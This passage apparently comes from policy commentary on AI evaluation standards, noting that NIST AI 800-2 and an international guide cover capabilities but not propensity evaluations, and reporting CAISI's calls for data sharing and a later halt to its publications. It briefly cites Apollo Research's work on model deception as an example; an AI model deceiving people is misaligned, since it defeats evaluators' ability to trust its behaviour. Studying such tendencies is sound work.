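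The current work also deals more with what models can do than with what they tend to do. NIST AI 800-2 focuses on capabilities, although many of its practices could apply to other behavior. The international guide leaves out *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Part of Apollo Research's work on deception is of this kind. CAISI invited suggestions on any aspect of the benchmark draft and was planning guidelines for more types of evaluation, so safety researchers could ask for guidelines on propensity evaluations next.

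CAISI also encouraged evaluators to share their data and transcripts. A few months later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own findings on leading models.
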